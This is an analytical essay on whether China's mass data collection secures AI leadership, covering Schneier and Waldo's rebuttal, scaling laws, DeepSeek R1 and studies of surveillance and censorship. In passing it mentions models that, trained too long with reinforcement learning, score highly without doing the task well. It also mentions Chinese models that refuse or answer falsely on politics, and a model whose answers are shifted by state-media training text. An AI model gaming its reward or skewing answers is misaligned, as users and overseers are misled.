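# Does China's mass data collection guarantee AI leadership? The argument of Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo

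## The claim that China's data would win the AI race, and the 2019 reply

In the late 2010s many investors, officials and foreign-policy writers came to believe that China would overtake the United States in artificial intelligence because it had more data about its people. They reasoned that AI systems learn tasks from examples, and that a country of 1.4 billion people with weak privacy rules can supply more examples than any democracy will. In June 2019 the magazine *Foreign Policy* published a short rebuttal by Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo, *AI Can Thrive in Open Societies*. Schneier is a security technologist, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and a board member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for online privacy. Waldo is a computer scientist who taught at Harvard after a career as an engineer at Sun Microsystems. A few days later Schneier reposted the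 essay on his blog as *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race*.

The dispute is about training data, the examples a machine-learning system learns from to do a task. Suppose a lender wants software to decide who gets a loan. Its training data are records of past loans, each listing facts about the borrower and whether the borrower repaid. The software uses a large array of numbers to turn those facts into a prediction, and training changes the numbers little by little until the predictions fit what borrowers did. Nobody has to specify which facts matter. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, described such a lending app in a talk on the Council on Foreign Relations website titled *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He gave the example of the charge left in an applicant's phone battery, which correlated slightly with repayment. Lee said that a lender that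 has made a million loans and then makes three million more will see its default rate fall a tiny bit with each one.

Surveillance data are records of people that a state gathers, or has others gather, to monitor them, such as street-camera video or purchases tied to an ID number. They can serve as training data, but so can records collected without state surveillance, such as a lender's loan book.

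### The claim and the people who made it

The belief that Schneier and Waldo contest has three premises: China collects more usable data than the United States, more data makes better AI, and the country that leads first will dominate. In December 2017, GZERO Media (2017), the media arm of the consultancy Eurasia Group, combined these premises when it asked whether Beijing would have "an insurmountable advantage" if AI was the century's most strategically important technology and huge data sets were the key to it.

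Lee and Paul Triolo, an analyst at Eurasia Group, argued this in a white paper on Chinese AI. Lee had a financial interest in the answer, since he had founded Sinovation Ventures, a fund that invests in Chinese start-ups, after running Google's business in China. Axios, in *New paper*, highlighted their central sentence, which said that a merely very good researcher with "a ton of data" will do better than a brilliant one with little. As evidence, they cited phone use in China, where people paid for goods by phone 50 times as much as Americans did, ordered food 10 times as much and hired shared bicycles 300 times as much. In one of the strongest versions of the claim, Lee and Triolo wrote that other countries would find this single advantage "insurmountable". But the phone-use figures don't measure how much better the resulting software is.

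Lee gave the idea its slogan the following year. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reported the September 2018 forum speech in which he made the comparison, citing mobile payment, meal delivery and shared bikes. The same month he published *AI Superpowers*, which became a bestseller. According to The Wire China, US senators "devoured" advance copies. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he roughly estimated that China had three to four times as many users as the US, each leaving three to four times as deep a record, so a Chinese company with the same skills and funding as an American one would collect about ten times the data "and therefore build better AI". The second premise is this inference from more data to better AI.

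Chandler (2018) explained in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* that Lee, the claim's best-known advocate, thought AI was passing from an age of discovery, which favours brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation. In this second age, competent engineers apply a known method, and access to data matters most. The method was deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations. Lee counted it as the only real breakthrough in six decades of AI. When he spoke at length, he also said plainly that he might be wrong about this, and that if another breakthrough came, the United States would probably lead.

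Lee was talking mainly about commercial data, such as takeaway orders, payments and bicycle hires, rather than state surveillance. When CBS News asked him about government control in *China's greatest natural resource may be its data*, he said the authorities could in theory access the data passing through Chinese telecom companies, but that it was too large and too raw to be useful for AI. He doubted that anyone in the government was mining it.

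*Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, is the fullest statement of the view that Schneier and Waldo opposed. They were not answering it, since it appeared in The National Interest in late 2019, some months after their essay. Allison repeated the Saudi comparison and added that the Communist Party had given China's top four face-recognition firms access to its database of more than 1.4 billion citizen photos. He also cited a venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese firms in this field had a million times more images than American ones. That estimate is hard to believe, because if it referred to the state database alone, American firms would have had about 1,400 images. Like Lee, Allison hedged his conclusion: China has the advantage "to the extent that the next decade is an era of implementation", and the United States has it if progress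 comes from breakthroughs. He reissued the article in August 2020 as *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?*, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as co-author.

Some people in China believed this too. Schneier and Waldo mention a Baidu executive who predicted that the country's connected population would supply the raw data to make it the world's leading technology power. The economist Stephen Roach (2023) wrote that China had for years assumed its abundant data and limited privacy protections would give it a structural advantage.

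The premise about dominance came mostly from people concerned with defence. Allison quoted the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, who said that whichever nation harnessed AI first would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield" for many years. This premise has outlasted the one about data. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race*, from January 2026, opens with the Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, which treated AI as a contest that one country would win, gaining overwhelming economic and military advantages.

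Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding objected before Schneier and Waldo did, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, their November 2018 review of Lee's book. They called it indisputable that China had more data but questioned what the data were good for, since a data set is mostly useful for questions about that data set. Chinese firms would be hard to beat at guessing which news stories Chinese readers want, or at recognising faces in street video, but the reviewers thought it far from clear how either skill would shift the military balance. They also doubted that the data were "usable". Insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat, had described the company struggling to combine the data held by its own departments.

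### A different claim: what AI does for autocrats

In January 2019, five months before the essay, the financier George Soros made an argument at Davos that is easy to confuse with Lee's. Soros (2019), in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum*, warned that the instruments of control AI makes possible give "an inherent advantage to authoritarian regimes over open societies". He had in mind China's planned social credit system, which he said would pool information about each person in a central database and use algorithms to judge who threatened the one-party state.

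That claim is about how AI helps autocrats, whereas Lee and Allison were writing about how data help AI. Either claim could be true without the other. A government could police its people very effectively with software no better than anyone else's, and a country could gain a commercial lead from its shoppers' records without becoming more repressive. Soros did say that some Chinese companies had caught up with Western giants, but he attributed this to the state's freedom to name them "national champions" while open societies must regulate such firms, and his explanation did not involve training data.

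The title of Schneier and Waldo's essay uses Soros's phrase "open societies," but nothing in the essay contradicts him. They say that China uses data for social control and uses surveillance in Xinjiang to oppress the Uighur minority. Everything Soros said about repression is compatible with their view that the surveillance won't win China the AI race.

### The reply, argument by argument

Schneier and Waldo start by comparing how the United States and China collect data. They use Shoshana Zuboff's term "surveillance capitalism" for the American system, in which hundreds of companies gather data for profit and trade it among themselves. The US government gets some of this data indirectly, as when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Google searches to map epidemics. Chinese internet companies gather the same sort of data but share it with the state, which adds its own records.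 Most services require a national ID number, which makes the records easy to link. Schneier and Waldo also correct some exaggerations, pointing out that China has no single social credit score, only plans to link many systems, and that surveillance in Xinjiang still takes a lot of human labour.

This comparison only slightly weakens the premise that China collects more usable data. Schneier and Waldo never argue that the United States has as much. The comparison does show that a country can restrain its government's surveillance and still have a great deal of data, because its companies collect it.

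Schneier and Waldo mainly dispute the premise that more data makes better AI. They argue that data must be relevant to the task and diverse in the right ways. A face-recognition system trained only on images of white men will do badly on everyone else, and adding more images of white men will not help. A system that learns what counts as success from past decisions will reproduce the prejudice in them, as mortgage and hiring software has done. If they are right, the size of a national database is a poor guide to its value.

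Schneier and Waldo also argue that the evaluation function and the design of the learning algorithm matter more than additional data. The evaluation function is the rule a system's builders use to score competing versions of it and keep the better one. More data will not solve the research problems in either area, they write, and they point to the Go-playing programs of the British company DeepMind, the later of which used no human games. This argument makes data the smaller factor, but still a factor. A supporter of Lee could accept most of it and add that, between two equally good research teams, the one with more data should still win.

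Schneier and Waldo dispute the premise about dominance by pointing to nuclear weapons, which did not make the first country to build them the dominant power for a century, even though governments did all the research in secret. They argue that AI is unlike the atom bomb project because many groups with modest resources can do AI research and most of the work in democracies is public. They also say open research will beat secret research because people can collaborate and exchange ideas. If so, a lead in AI is hard to keep, and it is more likely to go to the open research community than to whoever has the most data.

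Schneier and Waldo write that research teams publish their algorithms freely but keep their training data and models private. They don't pursue the difficulty this raises for their argument. Lee could use the same fact to support his own case. If everyone can download the same algorithms, data are among the few things that still set competitors apart, and openness makes a large private stock of data more valuable. In describing an age of implementation, Lee more or less assumes that the methods are available to all. Whether openness helps or hurts Schneier and Waldo's case therefore depends on how fast the methods are still improving, which is also where Lee thought he might be wrong.

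Schneier and Waldo conclude that the United States should spend more on AI research and keep it open, and that "surveillance is not justified by the needs of machine learning".

Schneier and Waldo concede that large data sets are "essential" to current methods, and that applying a great deal of data and computing power to a problem can work. They say more data may help face recognition, though not nearly as much as research into what to do with it. The Chinese government hopes its heavy spending will let it leapfrog its rivals, and they allow that it "may be right", even if much of the spending looks to them like a boondoggle. Their example is the education ministry's promise to produce "50 world-class AI textbooks", with no explanation of what that means. They leave open whether China will succeed, but deny that its surveillance is a reason to expect it to.

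### Guarantees, helps, is needed

Lee and Triolo's claim of an "insurmountable" advantage and Schneier and Waldo's closing claim that real progress in AI "doesn't need" surveillance could both be false. The debate conflates three claims of different strength, each requiring different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that mass data collection guarantees AI leadership, so the country with the most data will come out ahead even if its rivals have more researchers, computing power or money. Lee and Triolo came close to saying this in 2017. One country that had the most data but stayed behind would refute it.

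A weaker claim is that mass data collection gives a country a data advantage, other things being equal. A data advantage means access to data that makes the country's AI better at a given task, not merely more data. Lee and Allison held roughly this view, once their conditions are counted, and Schneier and Waldo concede enough that it could still be true. Settling the question requires an empirical comparison of companies that received mass-collected data with similar companies that did not, to see which tasks improved and by how much.

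The remaining claim is that AI progress requires mass data collection, so a country that declines to watch its citizens must drop out of the race. Schneier and Waldo reject this claim in their last sentence, and a leading system built without surveillance data would prove them right. Of the claims, this one would also put the most pressure on a democracy to loosen its privacy rules. If surveillance is only helpful, a government can still ask whether the improvement justifies the loss of liberty, which is a question that machine learning can't settle.

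## Does more data make better AI?

The answer depends on what training does with the data. Schneier and Waldo describe training as trying many versions of a system, scoring each one and keeping the best, a process "only slightly more refined than trial and error". This only loosely describes how engineers train neural networks, the layered systems behind deep learning. A network starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It makes predictions for a few examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong they were. The training program then uses calculus to find, for all the parameters at once, the direction in which a small change to each would reduce the loss. It adjusts them slightly and moves on to the next examples, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Engineers call this gradient descent. Researchers also compare finished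 networks and keep the better design, but this is separate from the training process itself.

Most of Schneier and Waldo's argument still holds after the correction. Gradient descent reduces the average error over its training examples. For the face recogniser trained only on white men, that average excludes errors on other people. For the mortgage software, where past loan officers practised redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, their refusals count as correct answers, so more records train it to refuse more reliably. Kai-Fu Lee's lending app avoids some of this by learning from whether borrowers repaid, but it has no data on whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

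However, Schneier and Waldo's loose description of training as picking a winner among variants may have led them to underrate the quantity of data. In gradient descent, each example can adjust a great many parameters, so a very large network can keep improving through an enormous number of examples. Picking a winner among variants would require only a modest amount of data.

### Go without human games

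Schneier and Waldo's best example of algorithms mattering more than data is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. They write that AlphaZero dispensed with the human games a year later, but AlphaGo Zero was the first to do so, in October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of self-play the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. That December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and its Japanese relative, shogi.

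AlphaZero is given only the rules and begins with random play. For each position, its network gives a probability for every possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program uses both to simulate how the game might continue, then picks a move. After the game, gradient descent brings the forecasts closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to those from the search. If the network forecast 0.6 for a side that went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and training reduces it. The adjusted network plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero included a step like the one in the essay, in which a new version replaced the reigning one only if it won 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped that step.

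Both programs used a lot of data. DeepMind ran 5,000 of Google's AI chips just to generate AlphaZero's games. But neither program used data from people, which is the kind China is supposed to have in abundance. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can generate as many reliable examples as it has time for. Nobody can simulate a borrower that well, and Schneier and Waldo themselves acknowledge that abstract games suit this kind of training.

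### Which data, and for which task

A month after the essay, Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, took apart the word "data". MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) divides it into five dimensions. The table gives Sheehan's verdict on each, following the summary in the South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

| Dimension | Meaning | Ahead in July 2019 | Sheehan's grounds |
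|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users covered | Tied | WeChat had 1.1 billion users and Facebook 2.3 billion |
| Depth | How much of each user's behaviour the data capture | China | Phones recorded meals, bicycle trips and appointments |
| Quality | Accuracy and consistent digital storage | United States | Many Chinese data sets were inaccurate, and American hospitals and companies had digitised earlier |
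| Diversity | Range of people covered | United States | Google and Facebook served more languages, ethnicities and nationalities |
| Access | Ability to obtain data, above all from public spaces | China | Chinese cities shared camera feeds with companies such as Alibaba |

The tie on quantity undercuts Lee's tenfold estimate, which relied on China having more users as well as deeper records. Sheehan accepts that China's records are deeper, but points out that American companies draw most of their users from abroad. Surveillance data fall mainly under the access dimension, where Sheehan thought China's reputation exceeded its abilities. Many cameras had no AI technology, and many of those that did couldn't store their data effectively or combine them with other systems. Sheehan called the ratings relatively subjective, and they don't show how much each dimension should count relative to the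 others.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Messier than Oil* that a country can have a data advantage only for a particular application. The country ahead is the one that first has data for that application stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. China could have such an advantage in recognising Chinese faces in street video, and economists have since studied the firms that do this. CSET judged that China's access to commercial data was unlikely to give its forces an operational advantage, because military systems need data from the environments they will work in and commercial models transfer poorly. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would gain little from data on civilian driving. This makes it less likely that China's shopping records would give it the battlefield advantage that worried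 American defence officials.

### Language models and the case for scale

The best evidence against Schneier and Waldo came after 2019, from language models. These models learn to predict text and improved greatly as companies made them larger and trained them on more text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of using what comes from training a predictor "on a very large corpus of data".

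Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the effect at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, which here measures how badly the trained model predicts text. N is the number of parameters. D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

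In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original constants fitted it badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the results. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With the corrected constants, its size term is 0.0815 and its data term is 0.0752, which gives a loss of 1.974. Doubling the text to 2.8 trillion tokens divides the data term by 2 to the power 0.3658, or about 1.29. The data term falls to 0.0583, which lowers the loss by 0.0168 to 1.957. A second doubling lowers the loss by 0.0131 and a third by 0.0101, although the third requires four times as much new text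 as the first. Even unlimited text would only lower the loss to 1.899, because the other two terms don't depend on data.

Even reductions in loss this small can matter a lot. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and about a fifth of the training text, and by the same formula its loss is only 0.026 higher. Yet Chinchilla, using the same amount of compute, beat it by more than 7 percentage points on a broad test of academic knowledge. A doubling of text is therefore well worth having. Lee's tenfold data would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.043 if all of it were suitable text and the company could pay for roughly ten times the compute.

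Researchers still use and build on the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed its practical advice to increase model size and text in equal proportion. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts loss poorly for models that use far more compute than those in the original experiments.

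So for language, more data did make better AI, and Schneier and Waldo underestimated the value of quantity. This gave surveillance no advantage, though, because D measures text, and the text that mattered was mostly public. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it trained the base model of its R1 system on 14.8 trillion tokens, exclusively from "plain web pages and e-books", mostly in Chinese and English. An American company can collect the same web pages, and DeepSeek does not list street-camera video or payment records among its sources. Companies rarely publish their full training data, so the share of private text used to train other frontier models is harder to judge.

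Public text is running short, however. Compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text, according to *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes data as the new limit on training frontier models. A supporter of Lee could argue that private records might set companies apart once they have all used the same web. But developers have found other ways to get more training examples, and the two main ones don't need a state's records of its citizens.

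### Learning from answers a computer can check

One way is to apply AlphaZero's method beyond games. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score for each attempt, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often provide one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, this way. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program compared its mathematical results with known solutions and ran its code against tests. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to the required format.

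Training then scored each answer relative to the group of 16 by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards varied. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers were right, the average would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer would score about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Gradient descent then made the steps that led to right answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

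R1-Zero had no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage. During 10,400 rounds of training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, one researcher said that R1 might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning done on language models up to that point in 2025.

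Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers credit that exposure for the model's ability to produce plausible attempts from which reinforcement learning could select. A model that wrote random letters would almost never reach a right answer, so every group would score zero and training would never start.

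The method also works much less well where no program can check the answer, as in most writing. For such tasks, DeepSeek used examples prepared with human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred rounds, because longer training tends to produce a model that scores highly without doing the task well. Some user data did go into the finished R1. DeepSeek trained the model that scores helpfulness on questions from public data sets and from users who had explicitly agreed to share them.

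### Synthetic text and better methods

The other way to get more examples is to have language models write them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) cites Nemotron-CC, a collection for which a model rephrased two trillion tokens. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained partly on such text can outperform the model that wrote it. They mixed ordinary web pages with web pages rewritten as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. For general web text, the best share of rewrites rose with compute, from under 10% at the smallest amount they tested to 32% at the largest. A model trained on the mix, using about a tenth of the training compute of the model that wrote the rewrites, predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than that model did.

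They also tested what happens when human text is scarce, using only 5 billion tokens of it. A 3-billion-parameter model's predictions got worse when it was trained on the same text more than three times. Adding rewrites of the text worked better than using human text alone at every size they tried, even though the model that wrote them was no larger than the one being trained and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens. All these models were far smaller than frontier models, and every rewrite was based on human text.

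Artificial data with no human source has a weaker record. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on artificial sequences in no human language, and it then needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of later training. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that the benefit shrank as the supply of natural text grew. Even with only 100 million tokens of natural text, training on them several times worked better than any of the artificial data it tested. So human text is still valuable, but it is hard to see how a database of faces or bicycle trips would replace it.

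Schneier and Waldo expected better methods to matter more than additional data, and there is good evidence that methods have mattered a great deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which all imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from a second stage, reinforcement learning. The scaling law would not have predicted this improvement. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the loss it predicts does not depend on that second stage. Epoch AI's *Have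 AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which include o3 and R1.

Progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The trend alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from more data, better data, more compute or better methods.

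Those causes are hard to separate in general. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of progress in methods could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten, and suggests that most of what researchers have counted as better algorithms might be better data. If so, Schneier and Waldo were right that relevance matters more than volume, but they separated data from research too sharply, since much of the research has gone into choosing and improving the data.

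## Does state surveillance help a country's AI firms?

In face recognition, it probably does. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, the economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) compared Chinese companies whose police contracts gave them access to a lot of street video with companies whose contracts gave them less. The companies with more video later released more commercial software. This is the best evidence against reading Schneier and Waldo's essay as a claim that surveillance data is useless to AI developers.

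### From police video to shop software

A police department that wants to find people in street video hires a company to write the software. The company needs the video to train an algorithm, and police cameras record far more faces than a private business could. The company can later reuse the video to build software for shops that want to track customers in the store. If the law or the contract prevents that, it may still be able to reuse the trained algorithm. A 2018 contract with a police department in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that government data were "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

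A police contract could also hold back a company's commercial work. Engineers working on a police system aren't writing software for shops, and a company with plenty of government video may stop collecting its own. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts that involved at least one of these companies, and 1,095 of the companies had won a contract. They counted each company's products from an official register of new software and major upgrades, and used a neural network to classify the products as commercial, government or general. The network identified the type of customer correctly for about 72% of the products that people had already labelled.

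They couldn't observe how much video each company received, so they estimated it from the number of cameras. They called a contract data-rich if the police agency's prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) had more high-resolution cameras per head than the median at the time, and data-scarce otherwise. They used cameras per head because a dense network records the same face many times, which makes the video better for training.

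### Separating the video from everything else

Simply comparing the two sets of companies would be misleading. Those that won data-rich contracts were already older and better funded, and had released 27 products on average against 21. Beraja and colleagues therefore used a method called triple differences. They compared each company with itself before and after its first police contract, which removes any permanent difference in size or skill. They subtracted changes that affected the whole industry at the same time, such as a national boom. Then they compared the growth that followed data-rich contracts with the growth that followed data-scarce ones. Whatever any police contract brings, such as money or prestige, should appear in both and cancel out. Their equation does all of this at once:

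$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,\mathrm{Data}_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is the number of commercial products that company i has released by half-year t. T marks how many half-years t falls before or after the company's first police contract, and Data is 1 for a data-rich contract and 0 for a data-scarce one. The term γ is the company's own constant level, α is the industry-wide change, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The β₂ terms measure growth around a data-scarce contract, and the β₁ terms measure the extra growth around a data-rich one.

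Three years after the contract, companies with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before it, and companies with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20.2% of the pre-contract level, is the estimated effect of the extra video. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 products. The gain came slowly, with about one extra product after the first year. Companies with data-rich contracts also released 2.9 more government products, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work.

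The estimate could still be wrong if data-rich contracts differed in some other way, such as coming from richer cities or doing more for a company's reputation. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for local income, the value of the contract and the tasks it specified, and the result barely changed. It also held among subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, where a new contract should add little to the company's reputation. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, or contracts in a company's home province, made no important difference either. Output in the two sets of companies had followed similar trends before the contracts. These checks make a causal effect likely, but they can't rule out that police in heavily monitored cities were better at picking companies that were about to grow.

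### How far the result reaches

The study covers only face recognition, an unusually favourable case because police cameras record exactly the data that the industry needs. Beraja and colleagues counted software products, which doesn't measure accuracy or sales, although they found that companies with more software had higher market values. Their data end in 2019, before language models became the main focus of AI competition.

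Every company in the comparison was Chinese, which is the most important limit for the question of national leadership. Chinese companies with more police video released more software than those with less, but this doesn't show whether either group would beat American companies. The gain to the country could also be smaller than the gain to the companies, since some of the extra sales may have been taken from Chinese rivals. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving government data to selected companies could discourage others from entering the market. They think the data contributed to China's rise in face recognition, but leave open whether surveillance states have an advantage in AI generally.

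So the study supports the claim that mass data collection helps with one kind of AI, but not the claim that it guarantees leadership. It also doesn't contradict what Schneier and Waldo wrote about face recognition, that more data might help but research would help much more. To test their view, someone would have to compare the value of extra video with the value of extra research.

### Can the data make up for the repression?

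Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) make a broader argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, starting from the conventional view that authoritarian government is bad for innovation. Censorship, they write, acts like a tax on information. In 2013, Peking University reportedly charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the worldwide one. Surveillance can also make people less creative. In psychological experiments, people who thought an observer wanted to control them lost interest in the task itself. Chinese universities have cameras in classrooms and apps through which students can report their professors.

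Karpa and colleagues suggest that AI may be an exception to the conventional view. A surveillance state collects huge data sets and can hand them to its companies as a kind of subsidy. The companies' improved AI then makes surveillance more effective, which produces more data. In deep learning, this benefit might offset or even outweigh the harm from repression.

They offer this as a hypothesis. Their main evidence for the benefit is an earlier version of the face-recognition study, so the two papers aren't independent support. They also concede that the gains in 2021 were mostly in surveillance technology. For self-driving cars, speech recognition and robotics, Chinese researchers often had worse data than their American or European counterparts. Local officials gained nothing by sharing data and feared doing so would get them into trouble.

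Like Kai-Fu Lee, Karpa and colleagues thought the United States might keep its lead if new ideas mattered most, and China might take it if large data sets did. Events since then don't fit either forecast very well. DeepSeek's R1 came from China but relied on a new training method rather than surveillance data.

### What censorship does to the data

Repression can also damage the data. Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) that officials whose careers depend on a statistic have a reason to falsify it, and that machine learning can't fix this. An algorithm trained on bad records makes bad decisions, and because few people in an autocracy are free to point them out, the errors feed back into the next round of data. Farrell later described the article's claims as plausible rather than proven.

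In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell described a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang (not the Yang of the face-recognition study). Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He then simulated the training of censorship software. Adding more posts from the censored network hardly improved the software, because people there had already learned not to write what censors look for. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could speak more freely, improved it significantly. In a later conference paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang called this an "authoritarian data problem". According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), another difficulty is that users keep inventing puns and euphemisms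 that the software has not seen.

Yang's result and the face-recognition study are compatible, because the two kinds of data differ in how easily people can change them. A frightened person can decide not to write a complaint, and an official can alter a statistic, but walking through a city without showing your face to a camera is much harder. Surveillance should therefore produce better training data on where people go than on what they think. Yang also tested software for censors, the product most exposed to self-censorship, so the result doesn't show that censorship makes Chinese AI worse at programming or mathematics.

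Stephen Roach made that larger claim about language models in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy* (2023). He argued that the models depend on information and that censorship "encumbers China with small language models". He underestimated how much text Chinese companies could get from abroad, as DeepSeek's use of English web pages shows.

More recent research has measured how censorship affects language models' answers. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36% of the time and Baichuan's about 60%, while no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's model also gave completely inaccurate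 answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

Missing training data explain only part of this. If they were the main cause, Chinese models should do much better in English, where the censored events are well documented. Pan and Xu found fewer refusals in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Both results suggest that companies deliberately restrict their models to comply with Chinese rules, although Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove it. The damage is serious for users who want to know about Chinese politics, but these results give no reason to think the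 models write worse code.

State control of the media also affects models built elsewhere. In a 2026 Nature study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of web text that developers use for training. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

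To see whether this could change a model's answers, they further trained Llama 2, an American model whose parameters Meta had released, on state-media documents. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese. They also tested commercial models. Human judges who didn't know which answer was which rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China's government than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. As Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, said in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a state can influence models it doesn't control. The problem is especially serious in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

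Waight and colleagues measured political tone rather than general ability, so their study doesn't support Roach's forecast. But it weakens the idea that censorship handicaps only China, because American developers train on some of the same distorted text.

### China's search for scarcer data

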